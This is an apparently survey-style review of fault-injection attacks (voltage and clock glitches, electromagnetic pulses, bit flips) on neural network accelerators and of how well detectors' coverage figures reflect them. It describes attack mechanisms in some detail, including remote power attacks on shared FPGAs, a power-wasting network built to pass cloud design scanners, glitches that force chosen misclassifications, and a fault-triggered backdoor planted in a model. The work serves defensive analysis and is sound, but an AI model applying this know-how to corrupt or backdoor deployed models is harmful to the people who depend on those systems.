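# How Well Detectors in Neural Network Accelerators Cover Fault-Injection Attacks

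## Faults, detectors and coverage in a neural network accelerator

A neural network accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. It multiplies large arrays of numbers and adds up the products, doing many of these operations at once. A fault-injection attack deliberately disturbs such hardware so that it works with wrong values. The attacker may briefly disturb the supply voltage (a voltage glitch), shorten a clock cycle (a clock glitch), fire a short magnetic pulse from a coil near the chip (electromagnetic fault injection, or EMFI), or change a few chosen bits of the model's stored weights (a bit-flip attack). Engineers have designed detectors against all of these, but they have mostly tested each detector against one kind of fault. Whether a detector also catches the other kinds depends on where in the chip a fault enters, and whether its published percentage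 shows this depends on what that percentage counts.

Accelerators come in two hardware forms. In an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), the manufacturer fixes the circuit in silicon. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) contains general-purpose logic blocks and wires, which its owner configures into a particular circuit by loading configuration bits. The common type of FPGA holds those bits in ordinary memory cells while the circuit runs, which gives an attacker an extra target. Flipping a configuration bit can change the circuit itself, for example by misrouting a wire, whereas flipping a weight only makes the circuit compute with a wrong number. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024), a study of radiation-induced bit flips in an FPGA accelerator, treats configuration memory as the dominant target because it makes up so much of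 the chip's memory. An ASIC has no equivalent, which is one reason why fault rates from FPGA experiments do not carry over directly to packaged chips, as *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out.

### One layer, step by step

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and combines them using weights fixed during training. The weights are stored in DRAM, the main memory, which is usually on a separate chip because the model is too large for the accelerator's own memory. They travel over a bus, the set of wires between the two chips, to buffers on the accelerator. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design in which one large buffer serves the whole chip and each processing element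 has its own small buffers for inputs, weights and partial sums.

For the arithmetic itself, a small accelerator that Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated is easy to follow. Its multiply-accumulate units form a grid known as a systolic array. Each unit holds one 8-bit weight in place while 8-bit activations flow past from left to right. The unit multiplies the two, adds the product to the partial sum arriving from above, and passes the new sum down. At the foot of column $c$ an accumulator completes

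$$y_c = b_c + \sum_{r} a_r\, w_{r,c}$$

where $a_r$ is the activation entering row $r$, $w_{r,c}$ is the weight at that row and column, and $b_c$ is the bias, a constant that also comes from training. The sum takes up 32 bits so that it cannot overflow. A rounding stage then shifts and clips it back to 8 bits, and an activation function follows, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In some layers a pooling stage then keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The results become the next layer's input or, after the last layer, the network's output.

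Instructions and configuration registers control all of this. The registers hold settings such as the size of the layer, and short records called DMA descriptors specify which block of memory the copying hardware fetches and where it puts it. A fault can occur at any of these points.

| Where the fault enters | What goes wrong | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM | A stored weight changes | Until the system reloads the model |
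| Bus | A value or an address changes on the way | One transfer, though the wrong copy stays in the buffer |
| On-chip buffers | A weight, activation or partial sum changes | Until new data overwrites it |
| Multiply-accumulate units and accumulators | A product or sum comes out wrong | The affected computation |
| Rounding, activation function, pooling | An 8-bit result comes out wrong | The affected computation |
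| Instructions, configuration registers, DMA descriptors | The chip does the wrong operation, or the right one on the wrong data | Until the next load |
| FPGA configuration memory | The circuit itself changes | Until the system reloads the configuration |

Not every attacker can reach all of these places. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can reach only the off-chip parts from those who can disturb the accelerator itself. Attackers limited to off-chip parts can still flip DRAM bits with pulses, lasers or Rowhammer, a software technique that repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory until charge leaks from the row in between. Memory that shares a package with the processor is harder to attack because it has no exposed bus to tamper with.

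The damage a fault does also depends on where it occurs. Jonckers and colleagues flipped one bit in a random register at a random clock cycle and compared the output with that of a fault-free run. In a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25% of the flips in the accumulator changed the answer. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, no register exceeded about 2.5% on the same digits. On small colour photographs, where LeNet was much less accurate, the accumulator reached 30%. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed an answer in any of the three tests. Flips in the accumulator do more damage because it is 32 bits wide, which allows much larger errors, and because it holds its value for longer. Rounding and ReLU remove many of the smaller errors later in the computation.

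Data reuse can spread the effect of a fault. A register that passes activations sideways through the grid feeds several columns, so a single bit flip there can corrupt several sums, as *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) found. Designs reuse data differently, so the same bit flip can have different effects on two accelerators running the same model.

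### Faults and fault models

A fault is a wrong value or a wrong step in the hardware, whether or not it changes the network's output. Specialists in dependable computing often use narrower terms. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) uses "fault" for the root cause, "error" for the wrong internal state that may follow and "failure" for wrong behaviour visible from outside. The broader definition of "fault" given here covers both the root cause and the wrong internal state.

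A transient fault disappears after the affected computation, while a persistent fault stays in memory or configuration until something reloads it. The difference matters a great deal for weights because an accelerator that only runs a finished model never updates them, so one corrupted bit can affect every later request. Lee and colleagues note that hardware used for training, by contrast, can often recover. Even a brief disturbance, such as a magnetic pulse, causes a persistent fault if it flips a stored bit.

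Many faults have no visible effect. Others shift the output scores slightly without changing the answer, or crash the chip, which is noticeable. The remaining outcome is silent corruption, in which the accelerator returns a wrong result with no sign of an error. What counts as wrong depends on the threshold chosen. Li and colleagues tried four thresholds for image classifiers, including a changed top answer and a shift of more than 10% in its confidence score. The choice made little difference for networks that sort images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, because a fault that displaced the top answer usually pushed it out of the top five as well.

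Any test of a detector needs a fault model, which is an assumption about where faults can occur, how many, in what pattern and for how long. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, list the fault models that attack research commonly uses. In some, the attacker flips a chosen bit or forces it to 0 or 1. In a less precise one, a byte changes to a random value. In others, the processor skips an instruction, an FPGA processes wrong values because its timing fails, or a stored value sticks permanently.

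The test method also restricts the fault model, sometimes unintentionally. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* notes that a simulation that flips bits in a network's weights or activations cannot reproduce a flipped bit in a program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) or in a DMA descriptor. A detector can therefore do very well in such a simulation without having been tested against control faults like these.

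### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage is the share of faults, drawn from a stated fault model, that a detector flags:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{faults detected}}{\text{faults injected}}$$

Published coverage figures differ in what they count in the numerator and denominator. Suppose a tester injects 1,000 faults, of which 700 have no effect on the output, 200 silently corrupt it and 100 crash the chip before the detector can respond. The detector flags 180 of the silent corruptions and 70 of the harmless faults.

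| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All injected faults | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |
| Silent corruptions only | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Silent corruptions and crashes, with each crash a miss | 180 / 300 | 60% |
| Silent corruptions and crashes, with each crash a detection | 280 / 300 | 93% |
| All faults, with harmless ones as successes and crashes as failures | 880 / 1,000 | 88% |

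Schirmeier and colleagues examine the last rule, which they write as $1 - F/N$, where $N$ is the number of injected faults and $F$ is the number that end in failure. Harmless faults and corrected faults count equally toward this score. The figure of 880 assumes that the system repeats the computation correctly after every alarm. The same chip with no detector would score 70%, since 700 faults have no effect. Adding idle memory to the test would raise the score further without preventing any failures. Schirmeier and colleagues conclude that engineers should compare programs by their estimated absolute numbers of failures instead of by coverage.

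The choice of denominator has a large effect on coverage in neural networks, because so few random faults change the output. In figures that Li and colleagues compile, a random transient fault changed the classification of AlexNet, an image classifier, about 0.38% of the time with 32-bit floating-point numbers. At that rate, 3,000 injected faults would produce about eleven wrong answers. A detector that caught exactly those eleven would cover 0.4% of all injected faults, or 100% of the faults that changed the classification. Li and colleagues reported 92.5% coverage for their own detector, which checks whether activations stay within their usual range, counting only faults that would have corrupted the classification. On FPGAs, harmless faults can be excluded even earlier, when choosing where to inject. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* injected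 flips only into the configuration bits that the accelerator's circuit depends on, which were less than 20% of its configuration bits. Uniform injection would have put more than 80% of the faults in bits that could not affect the circuit.

Harmless faults should sometimes be counted when calculating coverage. An alarm about a harmless bit flip mostly wastes time on a satellite, but it is useful on a device under attack, because the attacker's first attempts may well have no effect. A coverage figure can be interpreted as long as it is reported with its fault model and denominator.

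Even then, a single coverage percentage can hide a blind spot, which is a class of faults that can change the output but that the detector often or always misses. For example, a parity bit records whether a stored word contains an even or odd number of ones. It changes when one bit flips but not when two do, so its coverage is 100% under a fault model of single flips and zero under a model of two flips in the same word.

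### Three families of detector

Breier and Hou sort countermeasures by how engineers build them: redundancy, sensors, and algorithms with built-in fault detection. Sorting detectors by what they observe is more useful for judging coverage, because a detector can only flag a fault that affects what it observes.

Some detectors check the stored weights. The system computes a checksum or cryptographic hash of the weights in advance and later compares it with a newly computed one. This check can detect a changed weight before the network uses it, but it cannot detect a later multiplication error.

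Other detectors check the computation or its output. They may repeat the computation, carry an extra row or column through a matrix product to verify the sums (an arithmetic checksum), or look for implausible values, as the range check of Li and colleagues does. They can detect a fault regardless of its origin, as long as it disturbs the quantity they verify. A corrupted weight may not disturb that quantity if the arithmetic performed on it is correct.

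The third family consists of sensors, circuits that respond to the physical disturbance rather than to wrong data. Lee and colleagues describe an unusual one, a small encryption engine on the accelerator chip that encrypts and decrypts a value in a loop. A glitch that disrupts the accelerator will most likely disrupt the engine too, so the decrypted value will no longer match the original. The engine cannot detect a disturbance precise enough to hit the accelerator without affecting the engine itself.

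A few designs do not fit neatly into any of the three families. *BARE-AI* (2026), for example, uses built-in performance monitors against bit-flip attacks. Such monitors usually count events in the running hardware, so this design is closest to the second family.

### Random errors and chosen attacks

Much of the testing practice comes from reliability engineering, where the main concern is radiation. Natural bit flips are so rare that two almost never occur in the same run. For a program that runs for one second in one mebibyte of memory, Schirmeier and colleagues put the chance of one flip at about $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ and that of two at about $8.8 \times 10^{-27}$. Injecting one fault per run, at a random place and moment, is therefore a reasonable test. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), a study for space applications, flips one bit per inference,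 picked at random from all the inputs, weights, biases, sums and outputs. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) allows more faults but still gives each weight or activation the same independent chance of corruption. These tests produce averages over random faults, which are the right measure for a satellite.

An attacker need not follow any of these assumptions. Lee and colleagues explain that attackers search for the most damaging bits because networks tolerate small random noise. In one attack they review, 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network's accuracy to the level of guessing. A detector that flags 99.9% of random flips is of little use if the attacker's chosen bits are among the 0.1% it misses. Many searches for such bits need full knowledge of the model, though *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) addresses attackers who lack it.

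The assumption that faults are independent also fails. According to the overview in *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a voltage glitch affects everything that shares the supply, so it can produce many faults at once, while a magnetic pulse acts more locally and a laser can pick out a single bit. Some work, such as *AFarePart* (2025), nevertheless uses the same injected faults to represent natural errors, voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses. That may be good enough for *AFarePart*'s purpose of deciding which accelerator should run which part of a network, but it would be a weak test of a detector.

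An attacker can also adapt to the detector. Running a computation on two copies of a circuit and comparing the results catches practically every random fault, because two independent faults would have to produce the same wrong value to escape detection. Breier and Hou cite an attack that used two lasers to inject the same fault into both copies, so the results matched and the fault went undetected.

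## How voltage and clock glitches corrupt an accelerator's arithmetic

An accelerator's arithmetic circuits take time to produce a result, and the clock sets the deadline. Voltage and clock glitches cause faults mainly by making circuits miss that deadline. The multipliers and adders are not damaged and usually work correctly again once the glitch has passed, so most of these faults are transient.

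### The setup-time condition

Registers, which are small storage cells, separate the stages of a digital circuit. At each tick of the clock a register releases a value into the logic that follows, and the result has to reach the next register before the next tick. It also has to hold steady there for a short time before the tick, known as the setup time. The circuit works reliably as long as

$$T_{\text{clk}} > t_{\text{reg}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} + t_{\text{skew}} + t_{\text{jitter}}$$

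Here $T_{\text{clk}}$ is the clock period, $t_{\text{reg}}$ is the time a register takes to release its value, $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the delay of the longest path through the logic, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is the setup time. Skew is the difference in when the same tick reaches the two registers, and jitter is random variation in when ticks occur. Slack is any time left over.

A clock glitch reduces the left side of the timing condition by shortening one clock period. A voltage drop increases the right side, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026), a study of voltage attacks on FPGAs, gives a similar condition with a separate term for the delay that a voltage drop adds.

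For example, if the clock period is 5.0 ns, the longest path takes 4.4 ns and everything else on the right side adds 0.3 ns, the total is 4.7 ns, which leaves 0.3 ns of slack. If a 10% voltage drop then slows the logic by 15%, the longest path takes 5.06 ns, the total rises to 5.36 ns, and the result arrives too late. A shorter path of 3.5 ns slows to about 4.03 ns, for a total of 4.33 ns, and still meets the deadline.

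| Condition | Time available | Time needed, 4.4 ns path | Time needed, 3.5 ns path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | 5.0 ns | 4.70 ns | 3.80 ns |
| 10% voltage drop | 5.0 ns | 5.36 ns (too late) | 4.33 ns |
| One clock cycle cut to 4.4 ns | 4.4 ns | 4.70 ns (too late) | 3.80 ns |

In this example, every path longer than about 4.09 ns fails under the voltage drop, and every path longer than 4.1 ns fails under the clock glitch. A detector that checks only the arithmetic would therefore detect nearly the same faults from both. In a real chip, though, the two glitches reach different circuits, because a voltage drop slows whatever shares the supply, often for several cycles, while a clock glitch affects whatever shares the clock.

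### Which bits go wrong

Missing the deadline does not always produce a wrong value. The register stores whatever value is on its input wire at the clock tick, often one left over from the previous calculation. If the old and new values match, there is no fault. The same glitch can therefore corrupt one product but not the next, depending on the numbers involved.

The bits of a result also arrive at different times. When an unsigned 8-bit adder computes 127 + 1 (01111111 + 00000001 in binary), a carry has to travel from the lowest bit to the highest to give 10000000, or 128. If the clock ticks when the carry has updated only the five lowest bits, the three highest bits still have the values they would have without a carry. The register then stores 01100000, or 96, in which all three of those high bits are wrong. If the carry had updated one more bit, the register would have stored 01000000,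 or 64. That result has two wrong bits, so a parity check on the sum would miss the error.

Xu and colleagues used this effect to measure voltage drops. They built a 256-bit adder and chose inputs that force a carry across its full length. Deeper voltage drops stopped the carry earlier and corrupted more high-order bits. Weak disturbances mostly produced single-bit faults, while strong ones often changed three or more bits. Because they deliberately made the adder's timing vulnerable, the number of faults doesn't generalize to ordinary circuits, but the pattern should be similar wherever a long carry limits the clock speed.

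The single random bit flip that Jonckers and colleagues injected is a poor model of the errors that voltage and clock glitches cause. Timing faults tend to affect the slowest bits, which are often the most significant, and can change several bits at once. Errors in high-order bits are also large, so rounding is less likely to remove them.

### Voltage drops caused by another user of the same FPGA

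An attacker does not need physical access to the chip to disturb its supply. Researchers have proposed letting several cloud customers, called tenants, use one FPGA at the same time. Each tenant would have a separate region of the chip, but all of them would draw power through the same network of wires. A tenant whose circuit suddenly switches many gates causes a voltage drop of roughly

$$V_{\text{drop}} = I R + L\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

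where $I$ is the current and $R$ and $L$ are the resistance and inductance of the supply network. The second term grows with the speed at which the current changes. According to Xu and colleagues, it has become the more important one as chips have shrunk, which favours an attacker who switches a large load on and off in short bursts.

In *DeepStrike* (2021), Luo, Gongye and colleagues used such bursts to attack a neural network. They put an accelerator and an attacker's circuit on one development board as a stand-in for a cloud FPGA. The accelerator ran LeNet-5 on handwritten digits. The attacker could not see the network's design, inputs or outputs, but could measure the supply voltage from its effect on the delay through a chain of gates, as delay-based glitch detectors do. Each type of layer draws power in a recognisable pattern, so the attacker could tell which layer was running and time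 the bursts accordingly. Cloud providers commonly reject designs that contain the simplest power-wasting circuit, a loop of gates with no storage element. Luo and colleagues added latches, which are storage elements, to the loop, and their design passed the check.

The network's accuracy without an attack was 96.17%. Bursts during the second convolutional layer did the most damage, but even thousands of them lowered accuracy by at most 14%. Bursts at random moments lowered it less. The experiment showed that a remote attack was possible, though it did less damage than later clock-glitch attacks.

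Luo and colleagues also examined the faults by feeding 10,000 random inputs to DSP slices, the hard-wired multiplier blocks that FPGA accelerators use for multiply-accumulate operations. Some faulty outputs had no obvious pattern. Others were the correct result for the previous input, because the new result was not ready in time. With a large enough power-wasting circuit, nearly every operation failed. Designers often run these blocks at twice the clock rate of the surrounding logic, which leaves little timing slack. Luo and colleagues suggest this is one reason the layers that use the blocks were vulnerable.

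Repeated results could be hard to detect. A stale value is a real output of the same layer, so a check for implausible values will probably miss it. An arithmetic checksum should detect a single stale column in a matrix product. But if every column repeats its previous result, including the checksum column, the stale row will still match its checksum. Luo and colleagues did not test any detectors, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

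Voltage drops can also corrupt data before it reaches the arithmetic. In *Deep-Dup* (2020), another attack on a shared FPGA, a drop delays a packet of weights in transit. The receiving circuit can then read that packet twice, which corrupts the next packet. The multiply-accumulate units then compute correctly, but with the wrong weights. A weight checksum that covers only the copy in DRAM would not detect this, because that copy is intact. An arithmetic checksum calculated from the corrupted weights would not detect it either.

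A brief voltage drop can cause a persistent fault if it occurs while the FPGA is loading its configuration. In *Hacking the Fabric*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used such a drop to corrupt the configuration of a multiply-accumulate unit. After 1,000 multiplications, the unit's running total was about a quarter of the correct value. The fault remained after the attacker's circuit had stopped. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that existing voltage sensors would be too slow to catch an attack that needs only milliseconds.

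A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum that FPGA tools add to the configuration by default, gives some protection. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested it on simple designs that blink lights. The loader detected and rejected the corrupted design when the CRC was enabled. With the CRC disabled, the attack altered only one of three such designs. The researchers note that the CRC is off when the configuration is encrypted, so a user who turns on encryption could lose this detector unless the encryption scheme has its own integrity check.

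#### A power-wasting circuit that looks like an ordinary network

Cloud providers try to keep power-wasting circuits off their FPGAs by scanning each design before loading it. These scans have very little to detect in the Power-Wasting Neural Network (PWNN) of Xu and colleagues, because it is an actual neural network. Its weights and activations are binarized, meaning they take only two values, and a standard open-source tool generates the circuit. The harmful behaviour comes from the data. During training, an optimiser searches for weights and a pair of inputs such that alternating between the two inputs flips as many internal bits as possible. The network draws an ordinary amount of power on random inputs.

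The design passed the FPGA vendor's rule checks. Xu and colleagues expect it to evade scanners based on machine learning too, but they did not test this. They see more promise in monitoring the voltage while the FPGA is running. With a board-level monitor, however, the operator cannot tell which tenant caused the voltage drop, and would have to reset the whole FPGA and interrupt every tenant.

The victims in these experiments were the 256-bit adder and a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard. PWNN shows that a harmless-looking tenant can cause timing faults in a neighbour, but not how much accuracy a neural network would lose. On the larger of two boards, one copy of PWNN corrupted 2.8% of AES encryptions on average, and eight copies corrupted 99.5%. The precise single-byte faults that an attacker needs to recover the key peaked at an average of 11.8% with five copies and fell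 to 1.1% with eight. A stronger disturbance can therefore cause more faults but fewer precise ones, so testing a detector at only one strength covers only part of what the same attack can produce.

### Clock glitches on FPGA accelerators

Clock glitches have done far more damage to neural networks than the voltage drops in *DeepStrike*. In *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) attacked nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. With no knowledge of the models, they glitched 10% of the computation cycles and made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images. An attacker who knew the model and its inputs could make ResNet50, a widely used classifier, misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of cycles. The faults affected intermediate results in the convolutional layers and left the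 stored weights unchanged, so a weight checksum would not have detected them.

Later attacks needed fewer glitches and gave more control over the wrong answer. In *Derailed* (2024), Ordoñez and Yang attacked AMD's Deep-learning Processing Unit, a commercial accelerator design, running on an FPGA. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. The accelerator calculates these scores in order, up to 16 classes at a time, so the timing of the glitch determines which group of classes receives wrong scores. If the fault raises one of those scores above all the others, that class becomes the answer. Ordoñez and Yang forced up to 93% of inputs into classes they had chosen, without knowing the model's structure or weights.

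Such a short glitch does damage because the accelerator works on many intermediate results in parallel, up to 4,096 in its largest configuration, and one bad cycle can corrupt many of them. In a preliminary test on 300 images, a single glitch of a few cycles at the worst moment reduced accuracy to 20% for InceptionV1, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 10% for ResNet50. A fault model with one bit flip per inference is far too limited to represent such faults.

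Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, glitched an even later step, their accelerator's final argmax stage, which compares the class scores one by one and returns the class with the highest. A single clock glitch during a comparison made the stage skip a chosen class 80–87% of the time. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures presumably describe only the targeted class, since Malik and colleagues report no extra errors on the others and the drop in percentage points matches the success rate.

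Arithmetic checksums miss this attack because the multiplications, additions and scores are all correct, and only the final choice among the scores is wrong. Detecting it would require a separate check on the comparison that makes that choice.

#### Why the experiments disagree about the most vulnerable layer

In *DeepStrike*, Luo and colleagues found that a convolutional layer was the most sensitive to faults. They argue that convolutional layers involve more multiplications, and that a fully connected layer can absorb some repeated results in its long sums. Ordoñez and Yang instead found that faults did by far the most damage in the final fully connected layer. They explain that ReLU and pooling remove many errors made in convolutional layers, while errors in the final scores go straight into the answer.

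The experiments also measured different things. Luo and colleagues applied many bursts, and the number that fitted into a layer depended on how long the layer ran, whereas Ordoñez and Yang applied one short glitch at a time. The fully connected layer that Luo and colleagues discuss most was not the last in their network, so its errors still had to pass through another layer. Their network also used the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, so it lacked ReLU's filtering effect. The ranking of layers seems to depend on the attack and the design as much as on the type of layer, so it would be unwise to protect only the layer that ranked highest in one of these experiments.

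These clock-glitch results also depend on a powerful attacker. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out that the attacker in the FPGA experiments has access to the hardware design and control over its internal clock. An outsider with a finished product might not have either.

### Glitches on microcontrollers

Many of the other glitch experiments use microcontrollers, which are small general-purpose processors that run a neural network as an ordinary program. A glitch can make such a processor skip an instruction as well as store a wrong number. An accelerator has far fewer instructions to skip, so the success rates from these experiments do not apply to it. The experiments do allow a comparison of voltage and clock glitches on the same device.

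*A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), an unreviewed preprint, describes attacks on softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. The glitch ended a loop after the first class, so that class received a probability of 1 and all others received 0. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.74% to 9.77% with clock glitches and 12.51% with voltage glitches. Voltage glitches made the device stop responding much more often than clock glitches did. Counting those crashes as detections would therefore change the measured coverage of voltage glitches more than that of clock glitches.

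The countermeasure in the preprint checks that each loop runs the right number of times and that the probabilities add up to 1. It caught every attack on softmax in the experiments, but it would miss a fault in an earlier layer because softmax turns wrong scores into probabilities that also add up to 1.

Hommes and colleagues combined glitches with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model before deployment. The model works normally until a fault sets a particular intermediate value to a level that ordinary inputs do not produce. It then returns the attacker's chosen class. They report that both voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses can trigger the backdoor. A weight checksum would not detect the backdoor if the owner computed it after the attacker had changed the model, since the weights do not change again.

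#### Faults in agents that keep learning

A transient fault can have lasting effects if the device stores its result. Slooff, Etim and colleagues studied this in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026). In Q-learning, a program learns from rewards how valuable each action is in each situation. The simplest version keeps these values in a table and updates them after every action. In their test, the program had to cross a small grid without falling into a hole, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move.

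Voltage glitches changed the reward as the program read it from memory, most often to about 2.123 and sometimes to a huge negative number or NaN ("not a number"), a special code for an undefined result. The stored reward was unaffected, but the next update used the corrupted value and wrote the result into the table, where a NaN persisted despite further learning. Clock glitches had no visible effect on the same step. Slooff and colleagues attribute this to the step's simplicity, since it only loads a value from memory and performs no arithmetic. Testing a detector only with clock glitches would therefore not have shown whether it catches this fault. Clock glitches did give more consistent control than voltage glitches over the choice between exploration and the best known action.

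They also inserted faulty values into a version that stores weights instead of a table. Of 91 insertions of ordinary numbers, 23 changed the agent's behaviour, and it recovered from all of them. Of 39 insertions of NaN or infinity, 30 changed its behaviour, and it had not recovered from 28 of those after 600 more rounds of learning. In a simulated traffic-light controller, a single infinite value increased total waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4% of the table. Accelerators that work with 8-bit integers cannot represent NaN or infinity, so they would not fail in this way.

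Slooff and colleagues kept three copies of the table and took a majority vote, which corrected faults in any one copy. But the program reads the reward once and uses it to update all three, so a wrong reward produces the same error in every copy and the vote cannot detect it. They did not test an attacker who corrupts several copies during one update.

### GPUs and ASIC accelerators

Attackers can also cause timing faults in graphics processors (GPUs) through dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which lets software adjust the voltage and clock frequency to save power. Setting the voltage too low for the chosen frequency violates the setup-time condition without any extra circuit or physical access. *Lightning*, by Sun, Qiu and colleagues, uses this feature to inject transient faults into GPUs running neural networks. Ordoñez and Yang describe an attack of this kind on Nvidia GPUs that reduced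 accuracy by around 70% but required complete knowledge of the model.

There is little evidence on glitch attacks against ASIC accelerators. Hommes and colleagues' table of physical attacks on neural network hardware up to 2026 has seven entries that use clock or voltage glitches, three on FPGAs and four on microcontrollers. The only packaged accelerator in the table is Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, and the attack on it used electromagnetic pulses.

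ASICs are subject to the same setup-time condition as FPGAs, so late carries and stale results are plausible there too. How easily an attacker could cause them is much less certain, because ASICs have different slack and supply wiring and often generate their fast clock inside the chip, where an outsider cannot easily shorten a cycle. The FPGA experiments are a reasonable guide to the types of fault a detector on an ASIC should face, but not to how often those faults would occur.

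## How electromagnetic pulses corrupt memories, instructions and packaged accelerators

An electromagnetic pulse needs no connection to the chip, unlike voltage and clock glitches, which reach a circuit through its supply and clock wires. The attacker holds a small coil over the chip and sends a short, strong current through it. The changing magnetic field induces voltages in the chip's wiring. These can cause missed timing deadlines, as glitches do, or change bits in memory, which can keep corrupting answers long after the pulse has ended.

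### Induction in on-chip wiring

A closed loop of wire in a changing magnetic field picks up a voltage. For a small flat loop, Faraday's law gives its size as

$$V = A\,\left|\frac{dB}{dt}\right|$$

where $A$ is the area of the loop and $B$ is the strength of the field passing straight through it. The voltage depends on how quickly the field changes, so a weak field that rises very steeply can do more than a strong one that rises slowly. A chip contains many such loops, because its signal wires and the grids that distribute power and ground cross one another in several layers of metal. If the field through a loop 0.1 mm on each side changes at ten million teslas per second, the loop picks up 0.1 V. On a 1 V supply that is a disturbance of 10%, as large as the voltage drop that made a result arrive too late in the earlier timing example. According to Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The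 Weight of a Bit*, induced voltages can push transistors past their switching thresholds or disturb signals on a data bus.

The field of a small coil weakens steeply with distance, so an electromagnetic pulse mostly disturbs the circuits directly under the coil, whereas a supply glitch spreads to everything that shares the supply. A wider coil disturbs more circuits at once. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) scanned a microcontroller with a very fine probe and found usable faults in a patch covering only about 0.1% of the chip's surface.

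The effects of a pulse are only local up to a point, though. *EM fault Modelling* (2019), a talk by Dumont, Lisart and Maurine, includes the power and ground grids in its model of how pulses cause faults. Part of a pulse's effect may therefore be a voltage glitch confined to one area of the chip.

Laser attacks usually require the attacker to open the package and expose the silicon. Electromagnetic pulses work through an intact package, which Dumont, Lisart and Maurine (2019), in *Electromagnetic Fault Injection*, consider the technique's most interesting advantage. They add that there was little information on how this popular technique generates faults.

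### Timing errors, changed bits and skipped instructions

Early experiments on chips running encryption suggested that electromagnetic pulses cause timing errors. If the pulse briefly lowers the voltage in the circuits under the coil, signals there arrive too late, as they do during a voltage glitch. Late carries should therefore tend to corrupt high-order bits here too.

Timing cannot explain all electromagnetic faults. *EM Injection* (Ordas, Guillaume-Sage and Maurine, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped a chip's clock during the pulse so that no circuit had a deadline to miss. Single bits still changed, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. Ordas and colleagues find the demonstration convincing but note that it does not show which type of fault is more common when the clock is running. *Evidence of a larger EM-induced fault model*, by Ordas, Guillaume-Sage and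 colleagues, also argues for a fault model that goes beyond timing errors. Dumont, Lisart and Maurine propose an intermediate possibility in their talk, the "sampling" fault model, in which the pulse disturbs a register just as it takes in a new value. The register can then store the wrong value even when the correct one arrives on time.

A skipped instruction usually results from one of these errors. A processor reads each instruction from memory as a pattern of bits. If the pulse delays or changes some of those bits, the processor may carry out a different instruction, possibly one that does nothing. Gaine and colleagues found that pulses and lasers can both cause skips, although a pulse mainly affects signal delays and a laser mainly affects the bits themselves.

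*EMMap* (2025), a study of pulses on microcontrollers, lists skipped instructions and corrupted SRAM (fast working memory) among the effects of a well-timed pulse. It also cites evidence that pulses are much more likely to succeed when the supply voltage is lower. This is consistent with both timing faults and direct upsets of memory cells, since a lower voltage leaves less timing slack and makes the cells easier to upset. An attacker can therefore combine a reduced supply voltage with a pulse, two disturbances that detector tests usually apply separately.

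Unlike the other two results, skipped instructions can leave part of the computation undone even when every weight is intact and every completed multiplication is correct.

### Instruction skips on a microcontroller

Gaine and colleagues were the first to show how skipping a single instruction affects a complete convolutional network on a 32-bit microcontroller. Their network sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes and got 77 of 100 test images right. It had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and stored its numbers as 8-bit integers. The researchers simulated each skip, then tried to reproduce it with electromagnetic pulses and a laser.

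Gaine and colleagues began with the first convolutional layer, which applies 32 filters in a loop. Skipping the instruction that sends the processor back for the next filter ended the layer early. Leaving out nearly half the filters barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 75% and 82% in simulation. If the loop ended within the first few filters, however, the microcontroller returned its answer for the previous image, because the results for that image were still in memory. They give the example of an access system that accepts an unauthorised person because the previous visitor had permission.

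This is a larger version of the stale results that Luo and colleagues observed in FPGA multipliers, and a range check would probably miss it for the same reason. Neither a weight checksum nor a check on the sums that the processor did compute would detect it. But the attack shortens the running time, so counting instructions or loop iterations could reveal it. Clearing the memory between images would prevent the old answer from reappearing, but the new answer would still be wrong.

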